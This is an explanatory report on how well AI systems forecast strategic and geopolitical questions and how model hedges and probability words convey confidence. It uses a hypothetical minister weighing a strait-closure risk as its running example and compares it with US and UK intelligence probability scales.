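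Forecasters who rely on market prices probably inherit much of the market's calibration, including its faults. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, which found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A system that follows such prices could look well calibrated across a tournament and still be biased on the subjects that matter most to a government.

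The minister therefore has no sound basis for correcting the 30% up or down by a fixed amount. Researchers could get better figures without a new tournament by using the 423,396 resolved market forecasts that Dominus worked from, which ForecastBench has already published. They could sort these by subject and draw a separate reliability diagram for conflict questions. They would need to separate forecasts made with the market price from those made without it, because otherwise the diagram would largely measure the market's calibration.

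## Does forecasting skill carry over to the questions strategists ask?

Tournament organisers prefer questions they can score, with one event, one answer and a deadline a few weeks or months away. The minister's first question, whether the neighbour will close the strait within six months, fits that format, but most of the follow-up questions do not. The minister will want to know whether a naval escort would lower the risk, how long a closure might last, and how far the forecast should move if mines appear in a nearby port. AI systems have no comparable record on such questions, and the few tests researchers have run suggest that a good tournament score is only a rough guide to how well a system will answer them.

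### Conditional questions

Policy advice depends on conditional forecasts, such as the risk of closure if the country buys fuel, if it sends an escort or if talks fail. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 argument by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues that these forecasts matter most to decision-makers but that nobody can settle them in the real world.

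AI companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* shows a customer adding a condition to a question and getting the forecasts with and without it side by side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of catastrophic risks on which AI models estimate how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

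There is little evidence that AI systems answer conditional questions well. According to Alexander, the institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they had not fully grasped the idea of a condition. Alexander gives no figures, and the systems are now a year old. In November 2026, experts still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. They expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump.

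Lee and colleagues provide newer figures, using the strategy game Freeciv as a stand-in for the world. They paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times from that point with different random numbers. They used the share of replays in which an event happened as its true probability. Each of 24 models read a report on the game and gave a probability for an event. The researchers then revealed one fact about what happened later in the game and asked again. The right answer was now the event's share among the replays in which that fact was true.

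When the fact shifted the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of their revisions was so far off that, on average, the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals. If the minister asks what happens to a 30% risk when talks fail, a model like these will probably predict correctly that the risk rises, but may not distinguish a rise to 35% from a rise to 70%.

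None of the 24 models did as well as a simple rule that ignored the revealed fact and gave the event's average frequency in other games. The models also lost to that kind of rule on ordinary questions about the game. Someone who knew each event's true probability at turn 60 and ignored the new fact would have had an average squared error of only 0.015. The models' error was 0.119 even after they learned the fact, so most of it probably came from misreading the game rather than from faulty conditional reasoning. The researchers ran most models at their lowest reasoning settings, and a leading system with a good scaffold might do considerably better.

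### Causal questions

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a minister who reads it as a statement about cause and effect. Suppose that half of all six-month periods are tense and half are calm. The neighbour closes the strait in 50% of tense periods and 10% of calm ones, whatever the government does about fuel. The government, which can also see the tension, buys extra fuel in 80% of tense periods and 20% of calm ones. Over 100 periods, this happens:

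| | Government stockpiles | Government does not stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| Tense periods | 40, with 20 closures | 10, with 5 closures |
| Calm periods | 10, with 1 closure | 40, with 4 closures |
| All periods | 50, with 21 closures (42%) | 50, with 9 closures (18%) |

The forecasts "42% if we stockpile" and "18% if we do not" are both correct, but buying fuel does not add to the risk. Each row of the table shows the same risk with and without the purchase. The forecasts differ only because the government tends to buy when the danger is already high. A minister might mistake the 24-percentage-point difference for the effect of buying fuel.

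The error can even reverse the advice. If a stockpile deterred the neighbour and cut the risk of closure in tense periods from 50% to 40%, closures would still follow 34% of purchases but only 18% of decisions not to buy. The minister might then reject a policy that prevents closures.

A causal forecast has to estimate how much the action itself changes the probability. One approach Alexander describes is to ask for many conditional forecasts that hold other facts fixed, as the rows of the table do with tension. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster, but an AI system could work through them at modest cost. At least one company tries something similar, although Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

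Someone has to understand the situation well enough to choose the right facts, because a longer list is not always better. If the list leaves out something that drives both the purchase and the closure, the false effect remains. If it includes a consequence of the purchase, such as the neighbour mobilising in response, it hides part of the real effect.

Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. Each model received the characteristics of the disease and the number of infections so far, then forecast how many people would catch it in the following weeks. Some prompts added that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. The researchers ran the same epidemic with and without the vaccine, so they knew its true effect.

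All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. For epidemics without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat standard textbook equations that used the numbers in the report.

The models can thus allow for an intervention when the prompt includes a figure for how effective it is, as it did for the vaccine. But the minister's adviser has no such figure for how much a naval escort would deter the neighbour, which is what the minister wants to know.

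### Distant and open-ended outcomes

A government deciding whether to build a pipeline around the strait needs to look twenty years ahead, but there is little evidence that anyone can forecast politics well over such a period. In research that began in the 1980s, Tetlock collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts and compared them with what happened. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that the experts did barely better than "dart-throwing chimps". Tetlock later identified superforecasters who did much better, but the questions in the large American tournament described earlier closed within about eighteen months. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) calls superforecasters "an imperfect fit for long-term questions".

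The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covers a slightly longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, to forecast long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. This suggests that forecasting skill holds up over at least three years, but the results so far don't test it over twenty.

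Superforecasters have no long-range record, so comparing AI systems with them cannot show that the systems forecast well at long range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) argues for the institute's risk dashboard partly because the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy. That comparison comes from ForecastBench, whose results come mostly from much nearer events.

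When outcomes are unavailable, people tend to check whether forecasters agree. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. This agreement shows that the systems are not erratic, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because forecasters who rely on the same published research may share its mistakes.

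Forecasters can avoid some of the long wait by breaking a distant question into nearer ones. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends conditional forecasts for very long-run questions, where markets cannot produce decent estimates. An adviser could forecast whether the neighbour will buy more minelayers by 2028, and how the risk in 2046 would differ if it did. People could check the first forecast within two years, but the second would still depend on conditional reasoning that AI systems have not yet shown they can do well.

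The minister's other question, how much fuel to buy, depends on how long a closure might last, so a useful answer gives a range rather than a yes or no. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that most of the company's client work involves questions of this type or questions with several possible answers.

Lee and colleagues found that models' 75th-percentile forecasts, which outcomes should exceed only 25% of the time, were far too low. When models forecast quantities in Freeciv 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 55.8% of the time. When models used historical data from 1928 to 1962 to forecast measles in American states twenty weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded them 82.3% of the time.

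Suppose a system with this fault reports a 75% chance that a closure would last less than sixty days, and the minister buys sixty days of fuel. The minister expects the fuel to run out in a quarter of closures. If the system's error were as large as in Freeciv, the fuel would run out in more than half. Epidemics and growing civilisations can expand very quickly, and the length of a closure may not behave that way, so these percentages are not direct estimates for closures. But an error in this direction would be expensive for a government buying insurance.

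### Rare events and unprecedented change

Lee and colleagues found that models overestimate the probability of rare events, which may include the closure of a strait. They picked 940 questions about events in a simulated city, each with a true probability of 5% or less. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A ministry that asked such a system about twenty unlikely crises could receive several alarming forecasts and spend money on the wrong dangers.

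Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They selected events they knew were rare, while the models had to work that out from an incomplete report. Even a well-calibrated forecaster with limited information would overestimate the probability of events chosen this way, and underestimate the probability of events chosen for being likely. The more capable models also overestimated less. The result is therefore a reason to check a system's low probabilities, but it doesn't justify dividing them all by ten.

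By contrast, both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

If that forecast and the 5% for a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 had been calibrated and unrelated, both events would have happened only about once in 870 tries. That calculation exaggerates the case against the forecasters, since people remember these two forecasts because they were wrong. According to Alexander, some experts do not accept that there is a problem. But the 2022 tournament shows the same bias across questions that its organisers wrote in advance, which is harder to dismiss as selective memory.

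A likely explanation is that good forecasters start from base rates. This works well when the world changes slowly, but it makes forecasts too low when the rate is rising. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who forecast AI capabilities best did so by extending trend lines, even when the results sounded like science fiction.

Nardo reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that correctly predicted chatbots and AI agents, and found that its technical forecasts mostly held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Superforecasters show the opposite pattern, with a strong record on politics and a poor one on AI. Both cases suggest that forecasting skill is partly specific to a subject and the methods that suit it.

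A similar break with the past could happen in the strait. If cheap underwater drones let the neighbour close it without risking any ships, decades of quiet would be a poor guide to the next six months. An AI system might have information about the drones and still give too much weight to that history.

### A crisis as it unfolds

Strategic advisers often have to revise a forecast every day while the facts are still in dispute. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tests models on this task using the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The models' training had ended before then, so the outcome could not have been in their training data.

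The researchers picked eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by interviewing five people living in the region. For each moment, they gave the models only news articles published before it, a pool that grew from 158 to 1,787 articles. They asked 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran might try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Each answer had to include reasoning and a probability.

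The models were at their best on economics and logistics. On 1 March, after an attack on a tanker, they reasoned that a government fighting for survival would disrupt the strait even if its own exports suffered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that insurers could close the strait in practice by cancelling cover, without anyone physically blocking it. This is a good account of how a closure works, but it was not quite a prediction, because normal traffic had effectively stopped the day before, according to the online tracker described earlier.

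The models were less reliable on political intentions. On 27 February, they generally treated the American military build-up as hard to reverse. But when the researchers asked separately whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely, and the strikes began the next day. Gemini also gave Britain a much higher chance of joining the war than the others did, apparently because opposition politicians were calling for it. Claude and GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the absence of British warships from the Gulf.

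If this pattern holds for the minister's strait, an AI system will be better at describing how a closure would affect fuel supplies than at judging whether the neighbour will order one. It would then be more useful for planning the stockpile than for estimating the 30%.

The models' language also shifted during the war. At first they took "global war" to mean direct fighting between major powers, and judged it unlikely. As the fighting spread, they began to describe a "globalized regional war" with worldwide damage to energy and transport. The new description may have been more informative, but a minister comparing an early brief with a later one could not tell how far the change in wording reflected greater danger rather than a new definition.

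The study offers limited evidence of forecasting skill. Its conclusions come mainly from the researchers' reading of the answers, and they say they did not intend the study as a conventional benchmark. They also chose the eleven turning points after they knew the war had escalated. A model that habitually predicts escalation would look perceptive in this crisis, even if it would raise false alarms in crises that subsided. Harford warns that language models share with experts "a talent for plausible self-justification", so a persuasive account of Iranian motives is not proof of accuracy.

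In a larger study, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) directly tested how models revise their forecasts. They assembled 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with news that appeared later. They asked each model for a forecast before and after it read the news, then compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period. They chose the crowd as the standard because the final outcome does not show how far a forecast should have moved on a given day. For example, a reasonable forecaster may raise an estimate from 20% to 30% for an event that never happens.

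The models revised too little and often got the direction wrong. The best model matched the crowd's movement (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should move, not for probabilities, the best result rose to 49%. The larger models did worse when given the whole sequence of news stories instead of just the latest one, because they more often reported a change when the crowd's forecast had not moved.

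The scale the models had to use probably exaggerates this weakness. They gave most of their forecasts as whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a model that thought the news justified a change of two percentage points had to report either no change or one that was far too large. Any movement by the crowd, however small, counted as a change. The 49% result avoids that problem, but it is still poor.

The more serious limitation is that Yuan and colleagues tested only small open models, with up to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and they warn against generalising too far. In Lee and colleagues' Freeciv test, which ran a year later, the models usually got the direction right, and their errors in size went both ways. The two tests measure different things, but the newer one gives the minister no reason to assume that a current system always reacts too little.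 Its results are a reason to check how far the forecast moves after each important report.

### Weighing the case for transfer

Forecasting skill may carry over to strategists' questions because the work is similar. A forecaster has to find reports, look for precedents and weigh the incentives of the people involved, whether the question comes from a tournament or a minister. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but had changed position by August 2026 and now thinks that AI agents can reason through a question like a skilled human.

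Lee and colleagues' results give this argument some statistical support. They ranked models by their scores across all three simulations, which included rare events, conditions and interventions, and compared the ranking with real-world leaderboards. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) was 0.90 with FutureEval but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Much of the agreement may reflect that some models are more capable at everything. Once the researchers accounted for general capability, they could not rule out that no relationship remained.

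A buyer can reasonably infer from this that the better tournament forecaster is probably also the better strategic one. But a ranking doesn't show whether either is good enough. The models in Freeciv differed in skill, and all of them did worse than a simple average.

Forecasting skill may not carry over to strategy, because tournaments provide feedback and market prices that strategists usually lack. Developers can tune a system on thousands of resolved questions, but when a minister chooses one of three options, nobody learns what the other two would have led to. In Dominus's reanalysis of ForecastBench, no entrant clearly beat the market price, and a strategist assessing a secret escort plan would have no such price to consult.

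There may also be a limit to how accurate geopolitical forecasts can get. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argue that chance plays such a large part in geopolitics that trained humans already predict it nearly as well as anyone can. They expect that AI will never do meaningfully better than those humans. If they are right, better models will not remove most of the minister's uncertainty.

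The doubts apply less to the brief's 30% forecast than to a claim that an escort would cut the risk to 10%. The forecast answers a yes-or-no question with a six-month deadline, and AI systems have a good record on similar questions. They have no such record on claims like the one about the escort.

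## Do a model's words convey the confidence it has?

Most of a strategic brief is prose, and poor wording can misrepresent a good estimate. Suppose the system's internal estimate is a 62% chance that a closure will last more than thirty days, but the minister's brief says only that this is "likely". Recent studies suggest that current models can rank probability words by strength, but that the hedges in their answers are a poor guide to how confident they are. Readers then make further errors when they interpret those hedges.

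### Three signals of confidence

Researchers look for a model's confidence in three places: inside the model, in the numbers it states and in the hedges it writes.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, a researcher with access to these probabilities can read the ones for A, B, C and D. Without that access, the researcher can ask the same question ten times and treat eight identical answers as 80% confidence in that answer.

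To measure a model's confidence in a yes-or-no forecast, a researcher has to ask for a probability repeatedly and average the results. Counting "yes" and "no" answers does not work, because a model that gives a long closure a 62% chance should answer "yes" every time, and the count would suggest 100%.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared confidence signals in 23 small and medium-sized open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They converted hedges into probabilities based on how people interpreted them. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and, last, the numbers the models stated. Those numbers tended to be multiples of five. Some answers expressed less than 25% confidence, although a blind guess among four options is right 25%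 of the time.

Asking for a hedge also made the models' token probabilities less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was 0.11 when the models only chose a letter and 0.28 when they had to phrase the answer with a hedge.

The ranking changed when the researchers removed the answer options and let some of the models write freely. Hedges then had an error of 0.490. The error for token probabilities was 0.537, partly because a sentence's probability also depends on how natural its wording is. Writing a brief is closer to this task than to a multiple-choice exam, and errors this large would make either signal almost useless without correction.

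Results from other comparisons differ on which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated numbers, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement among repeated answers. It shows that the result can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same. A ministry may have little choice of signal anyway, because developers often hide token probabilities and repeated sampling is expensive, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*.

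### Official scales for probability words

Intelligence agencies faced the same problem with human analysts and responded by giving probability words fixed meanings. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides the probability scale into seven bands. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

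| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
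| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

An estimate of 62% is "likely" on both scales. An estimate of 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale but "a realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds more worrying. The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands and has no term for exactly 50%.

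Even a reader who knows the scale may not learn enough from a verbal estimate to decide. In the first fuel example, extra supplies were worth buying whenever the probability of closure exceeded 25%. The American band for "unlikely" runs from 20% to 45%, so the word can mean a probability on either side of that threshold.

British guidance also warns analysts against words such as "might", which imply a judgment without stating it. An analyst who writes that the neighbour "might" close the strait could mean almost any probability. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (PHIA stands for Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) tells analysts to explain any probability words they use that are not in the yardstick.

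### Likelihood and analytic confidence

These scales describe how likely an event is. The American directive forbids analysts to state that likelihood in the same sentence as their analytic confidence, which is their rating of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. A minister who reads "we have low confidence that a closure is likely to last more than thirty days" could take that to mean that the closure will probably be short. The analyst may instead write, "A closure is likely to last more than thirty days. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a single source."

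American agencies have applied the idea inconsistently. A 2019 research paper, which ODNI (2024) later released, traces much of the trouble to the 2007 version of the directive, which told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define "confidence". Most agencies settled on three levels (high, moderate and low) but disagreed about how to choose between them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. "Moderate" seems to have become the default.

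Senior readers complained that they could not follow the results. In 2013 a deputy director ordered analysts to separate the two ratings in the President's Daily Brief and some other products, and the 2015 directive made this a general rule. The confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018. The paper offers four options: clarify the guidance on confidence levels, make the levels more rigorous, replace them, or change nothing.

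Better definitions may not be enough, because both ratings depend on the same evidence. The paper gives the example of an analyst who says that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in that judgment. This makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. An estimate of 50%, however, can come from excellent evidence, as with a coin toss, or from almost none. The confidence rating is therefore most informative when the estimate is near the middle of the scale.

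The British definition is more useful because it covers how stable an estimate is as well as how sound. Analysts rate the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2023) similarly recommends giving a precise estimate and saying separately how firm it is, instead of making the estimate vague. The minister's adviser could write that the probability is 62%, but that one good report on the neighbour's minesweepers could move it to 40% or 80%.

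### How people read the words

During planning for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair", and General Gray thought its misinterpretation was one of the main misunderstandings of the whole project. In 1977 he still regretted not having insisted on figures, according to a history by Wyden quoted in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018).

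Some words are much vaguer than others. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on people and language models, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. "Likely" has a narrower range. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined ratings from psychological studies into a table of 115 expressions, which puts "likely" at about 66% and "very likely" at about 85%.

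An average doesn't show how much readers disagree, and a single reader may have a range in mind rather than one number. Terranova and colleagues asked people for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI system's phrase might express. English speakers' ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average, nearly as wide as the official American range for "likely". Some people's ranges for the same phrase did not overlap.

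Readers also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event it describes is common or has serious consequences, according to Ulmer and colleagues. In one experiment, people thought "possible" meant a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although both were equally common. Closing a strait is rare but serious, so these effects could shift the minister's interpretation in opposite directions.

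Translation adds another source of error. In Terranova and colleagues' study, Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to low-certainty phrases than speakers of most other languages did, while Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to high-certainty phrases. Only seven to ten people rated the phrases in each language, so the study is better evidence that these differences exist than of how large they are. Two allied governments could draw different conclusions from accurate translations of the same brief.

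### What "likely" costs the minister

In the minister's brief, the system expressed an estimate of 62% as "a closure is likely to last more than thirty days". A reader who follows the American scale can take "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 80%.

Suppose the minister has already bought thirty days of fuel and is considering thirty more. The extra fuel costs 84 million and would save 400 million if a closure lasted more than thirty days. The probability of any closure is 30%. If p is the probability that a closure lasts that long, the expected saving is 0.30 × p × 400 million, which exceeds the cost when p is above 70%.

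| Minister's reading of "likely" | Expected saving the minister calculates | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 66 million | Do not buy |
| 62% (the system's estimate) | 74.4 million | Do not buy |
| 80% | 96 million | Buy |

If the system's estimate is right, the minister who reads "likely" as 80% spends 84 million for an expected saving of 74.4 million. The decision is wrong even though the system used the correct word and 80% is within the official range for that word.

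The Brier score can separate the effect of rounding from the effect of misreading, because any misstatement adds the square of its size to the expected score. If the minister takes the midpoint of the band, 67.5%, the misstatement adds 0.055², about 0.003. If the minister takes 80%, it adds 0.18², about 0.032, which is more than ten times as much. Rounding alone does modest damage here, and most of the risk comes from leaving the reader to choose a number within the band.

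Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts from the large American tournament to match common verbal categories, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. It therefore discarded real information, because accuracy would not have fallen systematically if the differences between forecasters' 60% and 70% forecasts were just noise.

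The loss depends on how wide the category is and how skilled the forecaster is. If correct estimates were spread evenly across the American band for "likely", replacing them all with the midpoint would add about 0.005 to the average Brier score. A model whose 60% and 70% forecasts come true equally often would lose nothing.

### How models read and choose the words

Models have learned much of the ordinary meaning of probability words from human text. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with people on some but not all of these words, and that the models' interpretations shifted when the prompt used a gendered role or a Chinese context.

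In a more recent study, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, including several from 2025 and 2026. They asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages from twenty earlier studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

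The models gave most of the other words somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The models' average values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people, a gap of about five percentage points per word. The bias seemed slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the researchers call the evidence for this only suggestive.

If a model uses "unlikely" for the same probability it assigns to the word when reading, people will tend to think a danger is less probable than the model estimated. A five-point gap is small compared with the disagreement among human readers, but it could matter near a threshold such as 25%. The human averages come from old studies, so part of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words.

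To test whether the models used words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave each one a number and asked for a suitable word, then gave the word back in a separate request and asked for a number. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.8 for the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, which would have done better by answering "50" every time. A small model that rewrites a better model's forecast could therefore badly distort the confidence it conveys.

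*Consistent but Miscalibrated* gives a more pessimistic picture of the wording step. The researchers gave nine models 100 simulated probability estimates for an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and asked them to pick one of seven likelihood words. The models did much worse when they had to describe how uncertain the prediction was, which is a bad sign for the separate confidence rating that intelligence readers expect. In another version, the prompt stated the central probability, so the models did not have to work it out. They were still miscalibrated, which suggests that much of the error comes from turning a number into words.

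The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Most of the models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* were small, and its scoring method penalizes a model that never uses some of the available words, even if the words it does use are clear. Petridis and colleagues let the models choose their own words and tested more leading models. A leading model can probably translate 62% into a sensible word when that is its only task, but in a brief it must also form the estimate and write the prose.

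Models also have to interpret hedges in the documents they read. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most models ranked hedges much as people do. But according to Petridis and colleagues, it also found that models gave the same hedge a higher probability when they believed the statement it described, and that this bias was much larger than in people. If an analyst wrote that a closure was "unlikely" but the model already expected one, the model might understate the analyst's disagreement.

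### Do hedges track the model's own confidence?

A model could use words oddly and still be useful if it used them consistently. If it always used "perhaps" at 90% confidence, for example, a ministry could learn to read "perhaps" as 90%. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency, using 11 sets of questions.

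The researchers told the models to answer briefly and, when uncertain, to use at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences containing "perhaps" to find the model's average confidence when it used that word.

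A model's average confidence was similar whichever hedge it used. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of these averages was typically only 8% of their mean, so if the mean was 80%, most of the averages would be within about six percentage points of it. Even in the models with the widest spread, the standard deviation was 29% of the mean. The models' confidence in individual answers varied much more, generally covering the whole range from 0% to 100%.

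The same hedge also conveyed different levels of confidence on different tasks. The average confidence behind a hedge on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence on similar questions with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. A ministry that learned what a model's hedges meant on economic questions could not safely assume they meant the same on military ones.

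Most models appeared to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but this partly reflected the difference between hedging and not hedging. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation was 0.88 with plain statements counted as a kind of hedge and 0.27 without them. Larger models used hedges more consistently but distinguished less between them. The minister can reasonably treat a hedge as a reason to check a claim, but "probably" may not mark a safer claim than "possibly".

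Agreement between samples is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. The researchers also used general questions rather than forecasts, and did not give the models an official scale. A system with explicit definitions might do better.

Duan and colleagues tested whether models' hedges matched the correctness of their answers. Their table of how people interpret hedges predicted which answers were correct better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on school mathematics problems. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one was worded more confidently only about 41% of the time.

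They also calculated the probability for each word that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right. For "very likely" it was 36%, compared with 85% for people, and for "likely" it was zero. These figures reflect GPT-4o's success on one set of questions, not how it interprets the words, and a few wrong answers could push a rarely used word to zero. Still, they are a warning that the usual meaning of a hedge may not match how often a model is right when it uses it.

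One explanation, noted in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model's expressed confidence may reflect a learned way of communicating rather than what the model knows. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that the people whose preferences developers use in training favour plain statements over hedged ones, which would teach models to sound sure. Developers can instead train a model to match its hedges to its confidence, as *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does.

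The social setting of a request can also affect how a model expresses confidence. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in either numbers or hedges, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed it, often using both. Their calibration also varied sharply between roles. These models date from around 2024, but a ministry should still test its system with the exact instructions it will use, because telling a model that it is advising a minister may change how sure it sounds.

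### Should advisers have to give numbers?

The case for numbers starts with evidence that words discard information. Lewis points out that even rounding percentages to the nearest ten loses half the information, since it removes one of two digits. The second digit is useful only if the forecaster can tell 62% from 67%, so rounding doesn't necessarily lose half the practical value. Friedman and colleagues' tournament data show that people can often make finer distinctions than the standard words allow.

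Numbers also make it possible to check an adviser. If the minister's system writes "62%" on a hundred questions, anyone can count how many of the events happened, whereas if it writes "likely", they first have to decide what probability that word stands for. Many readers would welcome numbers, since Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer words when they speak but numbers when they listen.

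The British government defends using words instead of numbers by arguing that most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Ulmer and colleagues add that readers may trust a number from a machine too much, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misunderstand it. Another objection is that, in Terranova and colleagues' results, the numbers in the models' answers were even less well calibrated than the hedges.

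These are good reasons not to present a number alone, but they don't make a strong case for leaving it out. The British yardstick already ties each word to a range of numbers, so the analyst has to make a rough numerical judgment anyway. An explicit rating of the evidence deals with false precision better than a vague word does. Bad calibration is also easier to find and correct in numbers than in vague hedges.

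Friedman and colleagues recommend adding numbers to verbal descriptions rather than replacing them. This is easy with an AI system, because the model can state its probability first and a simple program can then look up the matching word on the official scale. That removes one chance for the model to choose the wrong word. Someone still has to check the rest of the prose for words like "might" or "almost certainly" that contradict the figure.

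The sentence in the minister's brief would then become: "There is a 62% chance (likely) that a closure would last more than thirty days. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on a single source."

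## What should an adviser say when no probability can be defended?

The minister's brief now pairs each probability with a rating of the evidence behind it. Some scholars think an adviser can nearly always do this. Others think some decisions should not rest on a single set of probabilities. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a probability can be worth stating even when the whole decision should not rest on it.

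### The case for giving a number

Tetlock and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman are leading defenders of numerical estimates. One argument for their position is that people who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. A minister who buys no extra fuel acts as if a closure is unlikely, and stating a figure lets colleagues challenge that assumption.

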